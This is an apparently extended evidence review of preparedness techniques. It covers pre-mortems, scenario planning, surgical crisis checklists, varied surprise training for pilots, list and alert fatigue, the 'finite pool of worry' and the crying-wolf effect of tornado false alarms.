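In a pre-mortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and works out why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularized the method among managers, and his *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) sets out the steps. After a briefing on the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone privately writes down every reason they can think of, especially reasons they would normally be too polite to mention. They then take turns reading out their reasons, and the project manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

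In one session, a team member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out that an algorithm for military planners would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it.

Klein supports the method with a widely repeated claim that prospective hindsight, or imagining that something has already happened, makes people 30 per cent better at working out the correct reasons for an outcome. He credits a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, but they did not find that. The behavioural economist Jason Collins points out in *The premortem* that their participants produced about 30 per cent more reasons, and that the researchers did not assess the quality of those reasons. The longer lists may or may not have included more correct reasons.

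Treating a failure as a fact seems to help more than imagining it in the past, which the popular version credits. Mitchell and colleagues separately varied whether an event was past or future and whether it was certain or uncertain. Moving the event in time made little difference to how people explained it, while certainty had a strong effect. This is convenient for planners, because it is easier to ask a committee to assume the power has failed than to persuade it that the power will fail.

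Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the full pre-mortem method on a plan for locking down during an outbreak of H1N1 influenza. Collins reports that 178 university students assessed the plan under five conditions, which included a pre-mortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons only. The pre-mortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as either list. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group.

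Two later experiments by Veinott's group used a less dramatic plan, a university telling students to change their passwords within five days of a suspected security breach. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found that among 53 students, those who imagined the plan failing lost more confidence than those who imagined it succeeding or who did an unrelated task. The difference was large (0.81 standard deviations), though each condition had few students. In the second experiment, with 43 students, working in groups lowered confidence no more than working alone.

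Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with. Neither team could check whether they were, because nobody carried out the plans.

Gallop and Bischoff (2016) came closer to testing foresight. In Collins's account, they randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six. Some teams learned to run a pre-mortem and others learned ordinary brainstorming. Each team then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse, which detonates near a target, to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. The plan came from a real project that had run into serious problems its planners had missed. A panel of senior faculty members scored the teams' work without knowing which method each had used.

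The pre-mortem teams found more risks that the panel rated both creative and plausible, and proposed better changes to the plan. They also found more of the "black swan" risks that the original project had failed to anticipate. This is the best evidence in this literature that imagining a failure can expose an actual one. It comes from between 17 and 25 teams and a single torpedo project. The participants were engineers and the cause of failure was within their expertise, an advantage that a ministry trying to foresee a wholly new kind of crisis would not have.

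EFCOG, a group of contractors for the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 pre-mortems from almost eight years at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear complex in South Carolina. It credited the technique with greatly improving project teams' ability to identify risks. This is useful testimony from people who had real projects to run, but EFCOG was promoting the technique as a best practice.

The largest set of experiments is less favorable to premortems. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in all, that Gandhi ran with Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer. Participants predicted basketball playoffs, made fantasy football predictions, set health goals or solved anagrams. Some imagined doing badly and listed reasons. Others imagined doing well, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did no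 such exercise.

The pre-mortem again lowered overconfidence, especially compared with imagining success. But it led people to blame their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, rather than on their own skill or effort. Participants who had done a pre-mortem were also no more likely than the others to take a later opportunity to improve their results, for instance by doing research or revising a prediction.

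The pre-mortem changed what people expected without making them any likelier to act on it, which is probably the most important result for preparedness. The participants had little at stake, and a hospital team reviewing its own generator plan may behave differently from someone predicting basketball scores on a website. Still, a committee that explains an imagined blackout by "we never tested the generators" has identified something to fix, whereas "an unprecedented storm" gives it a reason to do nothing.

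Sanna and Schwarz (2004) tested a related technique. They reported that students who first listed reasons they might do poorly were less overconfident about an exam and less optimistic about how long their work would take. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues tried to reproduce both effects in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy* (2018) and could not.

### Working through several futures

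Scenario planners say they avoid the trouble with vividness by having people consider several futures instead of one. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tried this on specialists while researching his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, for which he collected political and economic forecasts over almost 20 years. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, reports that experts shared ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position, so their probabilities had to add up to 1.

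In the scenario exercises, experts considered a wider range of possible futures in more detail, on questions such as whether Quebec would leave Canada. They then gave mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 100 per cent. Support theory explains why. Suppose three outcomes each have a support of 4 when an expert considers them closely, but any two lumped together as "something else" have a support of only 6. Each outcome then gets 4 ÷ (4 + 6), or 40 per cent, and the total is 120 per cent.

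Tetlock found the problem was worse among the open-minded experts he calls "foxes", who were otherwise better forecasters than the dogmatic "hedgehogs". Foxes were good at seeing how each future might come about, so they found it hard to lower the probability of any of them. An organisation that recruits imaginative people to write its wild-card scenarios should expect the same problem.

Probabilities that don't add up to 100 per cent are easy to correct once somebody checks the total. In a later forecasting tournament, organisers trained some participants in scenario development and others in probabilistic reasoning, for less than an hour a year. The scenario training included the rule that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100 per cent. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, counts the training programme as a rare case in which teaching people to overcome their biases improved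 their decisions. Many risk registers lack such a check because they score each entry separately and nobody adds up the scores.

Researchers disagree about whether scenarios make people more confident or less. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, found only two earlier experiments on the question, with opposite results. In Schoemaker's experiment (1993), MBA students gave wider ranges for quantities such as profit margins after using scenarios, which suggests less confidence. In Kuhn and Sniezek's experiment (1996), psychology undergraduates became more confident in forecasts up to five decades ahead, on topics such as world population and Chicago's murder rate. Only the second experiment had a control group. The MBA students also knew more about their topics than the undergraduates did, because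 they had chosen them.

Phadnis and colleagues ran three workshops at US transport planning agencies. The participants were invited for their knowledge of the region and included chief executives of haulage firms, transport executives and government planners. The agencies' heads told them that their views would feed into real plans. A few days before the workshop, participants said whether the agency should make each of a set of investments, such as highways, rail lines and ports, and how sure they were. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three or four scenarios describing the next 30 years, balancing the types of organisation in each group.

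Everyone read a brochure about their scenario beforehand. On the day, they watched a video set in it and discussed what it would mean for the region. Each participant divided 100 points among the investments by how useful they would be in that scenario, and vetoed one to three as wasteful. After lunch the groups compared their judgments and looked for investments that did well in all or most of the scenarios. Participants answered the original questions again after the morning session and at the end of the day.

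In the first workshop, 55 per cent of 343 judgements had changed by the end. In the second, at an ocean port, about 70 per cent of 285 judgements had changed. Average confidence hardly moved, going from 0.811 to 0.814 on the scale used at the port.

The workshops had no control group, because the agencies wanted every expert's considered view, and some answers would have changed anyway when busy people filled in the same form twice. But judgements became more favourable when an investment had done well in the expert's scenario and less favourable when it had done badly. The size of the shift depended on how sure the expert had been beforehand. In the first workshop, the share of "yes" recommendations fell from 80 to 73 per cent.

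Experienced people do revise their views after working through a scenario, and they don't simply become more anxious or more confident. This supports the advocates' case more than the student experiments do. It also means that whoever chooses the scenarios has some influence over which investments look worthwhile. The four scenarios were broad pictures of freight over 30 years, not wild cards, so the workshops can't show whether experts would revise their views as readily after a scenario they thought far-fetched.

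Experts also came to prefer more flexible ways of making particular investments after seeing several scenarios. For example, an agency might buy the land for a rail line now and decide later whether to lay the track. Critics of lists recommend a similar approach, and the experts arrived at it by working through specific futures.

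## Simulator trials of training for named emergencies

The transport planners revised their recommendations, but nobody could observe how they coped with the futures they had discussed. Simulators make this possible, and most of the useful trials took place in simulated operating rooms and airline cockpits.

### Checklists for surgical crises

The strongest result in favour of naming comes from a 2013 trial by Arriaga and colleagues at a teaching hospital and two community hospitals in the Boston area. Seventeen operating-room teams worked through 106 simulated crises, including cardiac arrest, massive bleeding, severe allergic reactions and air bubbles in the bloodstream. These crises are common across a large hospital but can be rare for any one clinician. Each team had crisis checklists for a randomly chosen half of its scenarios and worked from memory in the other half.

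Physicians counted the critical steps each team missed in each crisis. Teams missed 23 per cent of the steps when working from memory and 6 per cent with the checklists. Every team did better with the checklists, and the result held after the researchers allowed for learning and fatigue over the day.

According to Hoffman's *Crisis Checklists Improve Management of Rarely Occurring Events*, the cards listed the right actions, drugs and doses, and included a section headed "Have we considered?" In one crisis without a card, the team took more than ten minutes to start pacing a patient's dangerously slow heart because they had chosen too weak a setting.

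Few real surgeons volunteered, so stand-ins played the part. A more serious limit is that the same developers chose a dozen of the most frequent operating-room crises and wrote both the checklists and the measures of essential care. A team that read its checklist aloud was therefore reading out much of what the physicians scoring it would count. This is reasonable if the checklist is right, and doctors have good evidence of what to do for something like cardiac arrest. But every crisis in the trial had a checklist, so the trial can't show how a team used to working from checklists would manage a crisis without one.

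The teams also had a written procedure within arm's reach, whereas an entry reading "anaphylaxis" in a hospital's risk register would have given them only a name.

### Smaller gains in later trials

Most later trials also found a benefit. In 2023, reviewers pooled thirteen randomised trials of checklists and similar aids in medical emergencies. Teams missed 11 per cent of steps with an aid and 43 per cent without one. The size of the benefit varied a good deal between trials.

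Ebnali Harari, Altaweel and colleagues (2025), in *Augmented Reality in Enhancing Operating Room Crisis Checklist Adherence*, followed the Boston approach with 24 teams and four kinds of crisis. Teams missed about 30 per cent of critical steps when working from memory, 18 per cent with paper checklists and 15 per cent with a headset that displayed the checklist in front of the wearer's eyes. However, heart-rate measurements suggested that the headset also increased the anaesthetists' mental load.

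Sellmann, Alchab and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-based randomized trial of medical emergency cognitive aids*, tested 80 teams of German doctors, most of them early in their careers. Each team handled three heart emergencies, and half of the teams had a folder of guidance covering ten emergencies. The share of steps missed was 9 percentage points lower for teams with the folder, about half the gain in Boston. One reason is that these teams never used the folder in 41 of their 120 emergencies. When they used the right page, they missed 43 per cent of steps, compared with 60 per cent for teams without a folder. Almoite-Eeles and Foran, in *Barriers to and facilitators of using cognitive aids in perioperative emergencies*, note that staff still seldom use such aids in real emergencies around surgery, even where the hospital has them.

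In five emergencies, a team followed the wrong page, mainly because it had misread the patient's heart rhythm. Sellmann and colleagues report that these teams did worse than teams with no guidance, but the trial's scoring rule gave no points for work based on the wrong page, which made that result almost inevitable. In a smaller trial, *A simulation-based pilot study of crisis checklists in the emergency department*, the reader chose the right checklist in eleven of twelve runs and corrected the mistake in the other after 161 seconds. People seem to rarely choose the wrong plan when they have about ten to choose from and the right one is always included. Planners who have an influenza plan but face an unfamiliar virus can't be sure that they have the right plan.

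Dryver, Knutsson and colleagues (2021) report the least favourable result in *Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions*. They took a simulation manikin to 22 primary care centres in southern Sweden, where 347 staff did 100 simulations. The two scenarios were a man unconscious from dangerously low blood sugar and a patient who had a severe allergic reaction to a wasp sting and went into cardiac arrest. Everyone had just attended a lecture that covered both treatments. Checklists hung on the wall in 45 of the simulations.

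Checklists made no difference to whether teams carried out the ten necessary treatments. Teams with checklists were faster at only one, giving sugar or a hormone that releases it, which they did after a median of 632 seconds, compared with 756 without. This difference may be luck, because ten independent comparisons would have about a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one such result even if checklists had no effect.

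Many of the failures were practical. Staff used the adrenaline auto-injector, a spring-loaded pen, wrongly on 28 of 37 occasions, and in half of those they had left the cap on. In nearly one simulation in five, they had trouble finding the concentrated glucose. A poster that tells staff to give adrenaline is not much help if they can't use the injector. After the first scenario, staff could practise with their own equipment, and the median time to give oxygen fell from 186 seconds to 96 in the second. The second scenario was a different emergency, so practice may not account for the whole improvement.

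### Recognising, retrieving and executing

To act well in an emergency, a team must recognise what is happening, retrieve the right procedure and then execute it. Each stage depends on the one before, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose a team that has recognised a crisis gets 77 per cent of the steps right from memory and 94 per cent with a checklist, as in Boston. If it recognises the crisis only half the time, and does nothing useful otherwise, those figures fall to 38.5 and 47 per cent, and the checklist's benefit halves from 17 percentage points to 8.5.

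Naming an event and writing a procedure for it mainly helps with retrieval, since nobody has to remember the dose. It can help a little with recognition if the team thinks to look through the list, which is presumably the purpose of "Have we considered?". Execution needs equipment and hands-on practice. The Swedish staff had been told what to do and still could not use the pen. An ordinary drill can provide that practice even if everyone knows what is coming.

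An ordinary drill gives people very little practice in recognizing an emergency, because the instructor has already told them what it is. Research on pilots shows that this makes a difference.

### Emergencies that arrive unannounced

Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 working pilots in a realistic Boeing 747 simulator. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's summary, *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), reports that all 18 responded correctly when emergencies came in the form they had practised. When the same emergencies came in unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors.

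Since the same pilots flew both versions, differences in skill between pilots can't explain the result. The unfamiliar versions may also have been harder for reasons other than surprise, so surprise may not be the whole explanation. Still, these pilots had gone through every stage of preparation, from naming the emergency to regular rehearsal, and performed flawlessly in the sort of test that airlines normally give. Geven's explanation is that people have to learn to recognise an emergency in its many forms, and drills leave out this practice.

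*Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* (Hancock, Cruit and colleagues, 2022), a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, separates how frequent an event is (common, uncommon or novel) from whether anyone expects it at the time. Engine failure is on every airline's list of possible emergencies, but a pilot doesn't expect one on a given flight. A risk register can make an event less novel to the people who read it, but the event can still catch them unprepared when it happens.

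*Managing the Startle and Surprise Effect*, guidance from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), reports that surprise worsened the outcome in more than 70 per cent of the accidents in one review. The reviewers found that almost anything could cause surprise, including air traffic control and the aircraft's own automation. EASA concludes that training should be generic and transferable instead of specific to particular events.

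Annemarie Landman, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, had also found that pilots struggled with a stall they did not expect. In a 2018 interview with PsyPost, she called skills learned only from scripted scenarios "brittle", but said it was still unclear how best to train pilots for surprises.

Her group tried one method in a 2018 trial with 20 airline pilots, in a moving simulator that behaved like a light twin-propeller aircraft. All spent about half an hour practising engine failures and rudder failures. Ten pilots knew in advance what would fail, and repeated each exercise with little change. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong, and the researchers explained each failure after the first attempt. The researchers also mixed up the order of the exercises for these pilots and varied the timing, the side of the aircraft affected and the wind.

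In the main test, the pilots took off from an unfamiliar airport. The right engine gradually lost more than half its power, and later the rudder became mostly ineffective. The pilots had practised each failure separately but had to work out for themselves how to land with both. Nine of the ten who had varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten who had predictable practice. Of the other eight, four came down off the runway and four lost control in the air.

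Both groups identified the engine failure after about 20 seconds, but the pilots with varied practice better understood how it would affect the aircraft. At low speed, high power on one good engine can roll the aircraft beyond the pilot's control. As the aircraft slowed to the critical speed, the pilots with varied practice had the good engine at 19 per cent of full throttle on average, while the others had it at 56 per cent. Recognition in this sense means understanding the situation well enough to see what will go wrong next.

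Pilots in varied practice generally took longer to identify each failure, so the method looked worse during training. An instructor who judged the two methods by those results would probably have chosen the wrong one. The trial can't show how long the benefit lasts, because the test came soon after the practice.

The researchers also gave the pilots a surprise unrelated to what they had practised: the airspeed indicator gradually began to read too low. Both groups took about two minutes to work this out, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. With ten pilots in each group, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit, but the difference was nowhere near as large as the one in the landings. Varied practice seems to prepare people for new versions and combinations of the problems they have practised, but there is no good evidence here that it makes them better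 at handling surprises in general. This supports using one scenario to represent a class of events, provided that planners vary it.

Techniques for handling any surprise also have a weakness. Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery from startle and surprise*, surveyed airline pilots who had used one such method at work. They describe a "startle paradox", in which the techniques are hardest to apply in the situations where they would help most.

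### How far cockpits resemble governments

Operating rooms and cockpits have relatively few common types of failure, and people have dealt with most of them many times. A card for cardiac arrest records what has worked for earlier patients. A government's plan for a wild card is largely a guess about an event that none of its officials have experienced, so following it exactly may be much less valuable. In this respect, the Boston result probably overstates what a national plan can achieve.

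Governments also tend to have more time. Surgical teams benefit from a card partly because they have only minutes, whereas officials can usually look up a plan and debate it. Officials are also unlikely to be impaired much by startle, since a report of an unusual cluster of pneumonia cases would surprise a minister but hardly startle one. In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) had 26 pilots fly eight scenarios while sorting spoken numbers into odd and even. Pilots who reported being more startled, for instance by a loud noise or a sudden threat, sorted the numbers more slowly. Surprise, meaning that they had not expected the event, had no significant association with speed.

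Recognition, however, is probably harder for a government. A pilot has a panel of instruments and the authority to act on them, while officials have scattered reports from several agencies, and many of them must agree on what the reports mean before anyone acts. The failures of Casner's pilots could therefore be worse in a ministry, though these trials tested only pilots and medical staff.

Aviation failures are becoming harder to list in advance. Hancock and colleagues argue that as engineers remove the known causes of accidents, more of those that remain are unforeseen combinations, and "if this, then that" procedures can't keep up. They add that even a relevant procedure may take too long, and give the example of the airliner that landed on the Hudson River in 2009, whose crew did not have time to complete theirs. The CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, likewise reports that it is becoming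 impossible to train for every eventuality in a modern cockpit. It says training in broad competences, an approach close to capability-based planning, is becoming more common.

Hancock and colleagues concede that nobody can train directly for an unknown threat. The Delft trial suggests a compromise: people who run exercises can choose a named event, change its details each time, combine it with another failure, and let participants work out what is happening from the evidence. A hospital drill or a table-top exercise on an AI emergency leaves out the part that Casner's pilots found difficult if the invitation announces its subject.

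## Evidence on whether long lists are ignored

A listed surprise can shape a drill only if someone picks it and pays for the exercise. Critics say this becomes less likely as the list gets longer. Their complaint, list fatigue, combines three claims that need different evidence: that each added item weakens the impression the others make, that worry about one threat reduces worry about another, and that organisations with long registers act on fewer of their entries.

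A ministry that has acted on 12 of its 60 entries has covered a smaller share of its list than one that has acted on 5 of 10, but it has prepared for more events. Critics who want shorter lists need evidence that longer lists reduce the number of entries acted on, not only the share.

### How minor items affect serious ones

US regulators require drug advertisements to mention common side effects, however trivial, along with the dangerous ones. *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct-to-Consumer Drug Advertisements* (Sivanathan and Kakkar, 2017) reports six experiments, with 3,059 Americans, on how mentioning the trivial ones affects people's judgement.

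In one experiment, 804 people listened to a real commercial for Cymbalta, a depression drug. Half heard the full 78 seconds, and the rest heard a version three seconds shorter that didn't mention nausea, dry mouth or constipation. Those who heard the full commercial rated the side effects as less severe, although they had heard about more of them. Printed adverts and plain text produced the same result. The ratings below run from 1 to 7, with 7 the most severe.

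| Drug and format | People compared | Rating, serious effects only | Rating, serious and minor effects | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cymbalta, audio commercial | 804 | 5.62 | 5.43 | 0.17 |
| Lunesta, print advert | 400 | 4.41 | 4.09 | 0.25 |
| Abilify, one-page fact box | 399 | 5.74 | 5.33 | 0.37 |
| Concerta, advert text | 452 | 5.47 | 5.13 | 0.30 |
| Invented insomnia drug, short text | 400 | 5.85 | 5.52 | 0.33 |

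The pooled difference across the experiments is 0.285 standard deviations, which is small but consistent. A randomly chosen person who saw only the serious effects would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 58 per cent of the time.

In the Cymbalta experiment, people who heard the full commercial remembered more of the serious side effects than people who heard a shorter version, 3.18 on average against 2.78. This counts against the usual explanation of list fatigue, that people stop paying attention. But remembering more of the serious side effects affected how severe people thought the drug was only among those who heard the shorter version.

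Sivanathan and Kakkar's explanation is that people average the items instead of adding them up, so listing a headache alongside liver damage lowers the average. But people can't be giving every item equal weight. The invented insomnia drug had four serious side effects and two minor ones. If people rated the serious ones 5.85 and the minor ones, say, 2, a simple average would be about 4.6. The actual rating was 5.52, so the two minor effects together would have carried about 9 per cent of the weight instead of a third.

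If averaging is the cause, the problem is weak items rather than length. Fifty catastrophes would hardly dilute one another, but a register that lists a pandemic beside a minor disruption to a regional bus service might have that effect. The experiments also asked for one overall judgment of one drug, while readers of a register should judge each risk separately. The closest equivalent would be a minister who reads a mixed list and thinks the dangers are milder overall, and even that might not change what the minister does. Sivanathan and Kakkar argue that the longer list makes a drug more attractive, but they found only an indirect statistical effect through the severity ratings. The two groups did not differ directly in how attractive they found the drug.

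In the fault-tree experiment, people blamed the battery less when they saw every branch. This was a correct adjustment, not fatigue, because the extra branches were real causes. A longer list should reduce the relative importance of each item if the new items are worth including.

### What doctors do with too many alerts

Hospital software interrupts clinicians with warnings about drugs and reminders about care, and logs each response. These logs show what people did with a long list of warnings, not just what they thought of it.

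Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed more than 1.2 million reminders about things like vaccines and cancer screening, and 326,000 drug alerts, that 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City received over three and a half years. Clinicians were 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder for each extra one they received per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10 per cent for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, so general busyness doesn't explain the result.

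If the extra reminders caused the drop, adding reminders can reduce the total number accepted, as the critics claim. Each additional reminder per visit multiplies the acceptance rate by 0.7. Going from two reminders to three multiplies the number of reminders by 1.5, so the total accepted rises by 5 per cent, but going from three to four multiplies it by only 1.33, so the total falls by about 7 per cent. The median clinician was receiving 3.2 reminders a visit, roughly the point at which another one starts to reduce the total.

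That is far from certain, because the researchers compared clinicians with each other and did not assign reminders at random. They adjusted for how ill each clinician's patients were, but other differences may remain. They also found evidence in the opposite direction, as clinicians who received more *drug alerts* per visit accepted reminders nearly twice as often. Ancker and colleagues also cite an influential systematic review of override rates, which found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians dismissed.

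Logs of dismissed alerts don't show whether clinicians ignored them, and clinicians often have good reasons to dismiss an alert. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, call alert fatigue poorly understood and inconsistently measured. They interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia, some of whom said that an alert they had quickly clicked away could still be useful because it made them think. Others described clicking without reading at all, which a log would record as the same click. The doctors also complained that alerts were irrelevant or badly timed, not just that there were too many.

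In January 2014, a Baltimore hospital shortened its list of drug interaction warnings by dropping those of "intermediate" severity and keeping only the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) covers the five months before and after the change. Among orders that triggered a single alert, interaction warnings fell from 19,217 to 4,461, and the share that staff accepted rose from 2.1 to 3.9 per cent.

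Although the acceptance rate rose, the number of interaction warnings that staff accepted fell from 398 to 175. The researchers couldn't separate severe from intermediate warnings in the earlier months, so the rate may have risen only because the weaker warnings had gone. If shorter lists free up attention, staff should also have responded better to the alerts that the hospital didn't change. But they accepted 7.7 per cent of warnings about duplicate drugs both before and after, and their acceptance of allergy warnings fell from 21.4 to 17.9 per cent. Perhaps the list was still too long, since one order in six still triggered an alert. But this is the closest thing here to a direct test of shortening a list, and responses to the other alerts didn't improve.

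### Whether one worry crowds out another

According to the psychologist Elke Weber's theory of a "finite pool of worry", people avoid dealing with several bad things at once, so a new fear displaces an old one. If the theory is right, when a government publicises one possible catastrophe, the public worries less about others.

COVID-19 provided a natural test, because a major new worry arrived while climate change remained as serious as before. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) found that attention to climate change fell as attention to COVID-19 rose, but worry about climate change did not. They conclude that there may be a finite pool of attention, but found only limited evidence for a finite pool of worry. The result is more persuasive because it goes against a theory associated with Weber, who co-wrote the paper.

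*The finite pool of worry* (2022), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes a study of tweets about climate change from 2019 to 2021 that reached the opposite conclusion. As COVID-19 cases and deaths rose, the tweets became less negative and expressed less fear and anger. But tweets show what people chose to post, and the people posting about the climate during a lockdown may not have been the same ones as before. A drop in attention to climate change would explain the pattern at least as well as a drop in worry.

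Some critics make a similar argument about artificial intelligence, saying that warnings of human extinction distract the public from harms that AI already causes, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which still worried them more.

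With a sample that large, a substantial distraction effect would almost certainly have shown up. But reading a few headlines is much less exposure than years of news coverage, and participants could say that two things both worried them without having to give anything up. Hoes was suitably careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and recommends assuming by default that claims of distraction are false.

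That default looks reasonable for worry but much less safe for attention, which preparedness depends on. A risk committee that meets for two hours can give six minutes to each of 20 entries, or 72 seconds to each of 100. Its members may be equally worried about all 100 and still have no time to ask who will pay for the generators.

### What happens to the entries on a real list

A researcher could test whether organisations with long registers act on fewer entries by following registers of different lengths for several years and counting the entries that led to a purchase, a trained team or a drill. The comparison would have to adjust for the number of dangers each organisation faces, since those facing more also tend to keep longer registers. The studies of adverts, alerts and worry did nothing like this, so they support the claim about organisations only by analogy.

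The scoring in many registers can't be much help to a committee that is short of time. Multiplying two five-point ratings gives only 14 possible scores, so a register of 100 entries must contain large ties, and in practice entries bunch together even more. If the lowest likelihood band covers everything rarer than once in 1,000 years, a once-in-2,000-years event and a once-in-200,000-years event get the same likelihood rating, although the first is a hundred times as likely. A longer list needs a finer ranking than this kind of scoring provides.

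Since 2009, a group led by William Sutherland at Cambridge has published a yearly "horizon scan" of little-known developments that might affect wildlife. Most are emerging trends, so few would qualify as wild cards. *Ten Years On* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019), a rare review of a list by the people who made it, reviewed the 15 topics in the first scan using scientific papers and news coverage. Five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had become widely important, six had had moderate effects, one had had little effect, and three had not emerged.

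The review also looked at 12 conservation organisations. Over the decade, the share of them working on a topic rose for nine topics and fell for six. Some of the declines were presumably sensible, because some of the problems never arrived. But only four topics had little or no effect, so at least two of the declines involved topics that turned out to matter. Organisations reduced their work on some topics they should have kept, even though the list had only 15 entries and was compiled by experts in their own field.

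The nine increases don't show that the list worked. Conservation groups would surely have taken up microplastics without it, and the review doesn't compare the listed topics with ones the scan left out. Sutherland and colleagues acknowledge in *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* that nobody can determine whether listing an issue affected how it developed. The first scan was also short, so its record can't show what would have happened to a list of a hundred.

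The 2026 scan looks back at six issues from the 2016 list. One was the danger that melting ice would open the central Arctic Ocean to unregulated fishing. An international agreement that took effect in 2021 prevents this for at least 16 years. People who make such lists hope for this outcome, but the negotiators may never have seen the 2016 list. Another issue was artificial superintelligence, which the scan counts as having developed rapidly. Its examples are mostly AI that identifies species and sorts sound recordings. These tools are useful to conservationists, but they match the 2016 entry only loosely, and counting loose matches makes any list look better at prediction.

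The group takes list fatigue into account when it compiles the scans. For 2026, its 26 members proposed 96 issues, merged or dropped some, and scored the remaining 88. Each member received the issues in one of three orders, to counteract the fatigue of scoring so many. The group then discussed 35 issues and published 15.

### Tiering, spotlights and named owners

People who maintain registers know the complaint that long lists are ignored. Their standard responses are to sort entries into tiers by seriousness, publish short "spotlights" on a few risks at a time, or make a named person responsible for each entry.

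Tiering has the most evidence. In the experiment with the invented insomnia drug, Sivanathan and Kakkar showed another group all six side effects, with the serious ones in large, bold, red type. This group rated the side effects at 5.84, almost the same as the 5.85 given by people who saw only the serious ones. Highlighting therefore removed the dilution without shortening the list.

Tiering also seems to change what clinicians do. In a study of past hospital records, *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009) found that prescribers followed warnings more often when the software presented them by severity. A later survey paper, *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*, puts that study's compliance rates for the most severe warnings at 100 per cent with tiering and 34 per cent without.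 A rate of 100 per cent is suspiciously high for busy people choosing freely. The software may have left them little choice, whereas a register can't stop a minister from proceeding. In a narrative review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma (2026) note that tiered alerts have been shown to be feasible only in single-site studies.

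Tiers work only if the compilers put entries in the right ones. Pharmacologists know fairly well which drug combinations kill people, but the compilers of a national risk register have much less evidence to work from. Low-probability events tend to end up in the bottom tier, where a wrongly placed wild card may get even less attention than it would on a flat list.

Neither the advert experiments nor the alert studies tested spotlights. Spotlights plausibly help, because a minister is more likely to read two pages than two hundred. But if attention is finite, as Sisco and colleagues' results suggest, a spotlight on solar storms takes some attention away from everything else on the register. That is worthwhile when the spotlight picks out something important that people have neglected, but not when it follows the news.

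The hospital data are indirect evidence on whether naming an owner for each entry helps. Each alert goes to an identifiable clinician who is responsible for the patient, which is about as clear as ownership gets. Yet the median clinician in Ancker and colleagues' study accepted only 19 per cent of reminders and almost no drug alerts. Naming a person is evidently not enough when that person has thousands of items a year to deal with. Ownership might still help by dividing up the list, since 25 officials who share 50 entries have only two each, although whoever checks on them still has all 50.

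The owner's role may also matter. Nurse practitioners in the same study were more than four times as likely as physicians to accept a drug alert, though each group accepted fewer than one in a hundred.

A government could test all three remedies fairly cheaply. It could send some local authorities the full register, send others a tiered version or a single spotlighted risk, and ask another group to name an owner for each entry. A year later, it could compare how many drills each group had held.

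## Evidence on false alarms and crying wolf

People could stop paying attention even to a short list with an owner for every entry if the listed events keep failing to happen. The best evidence on this comes from tornado warnings in the United States, because about three in four are false alarms. The National Weather Service tracks the false-alarm ratio, which is the share of warnings for which no tornado touches down in the warned area at the warned time.

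A Weather Service office can lower its false alarm ratio by issuing fewer tornado warnings, but it will then miss more tornadoes. The Weather Service has put more emphasis on avoiding false alarms since about 2012, and both the ratio and the share of tornadoes it warns about have fallen. If false alarms don't make people less likely to respond to later warnings, reducing them wasn't worth missing more tornadoes.

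### Deaths where false alarms are common

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 with the false-alarm ratio in the area each tornado hit. After adjusting for factors such as tornado strength and warning time, they found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries, depending on how they defined the area and the period.

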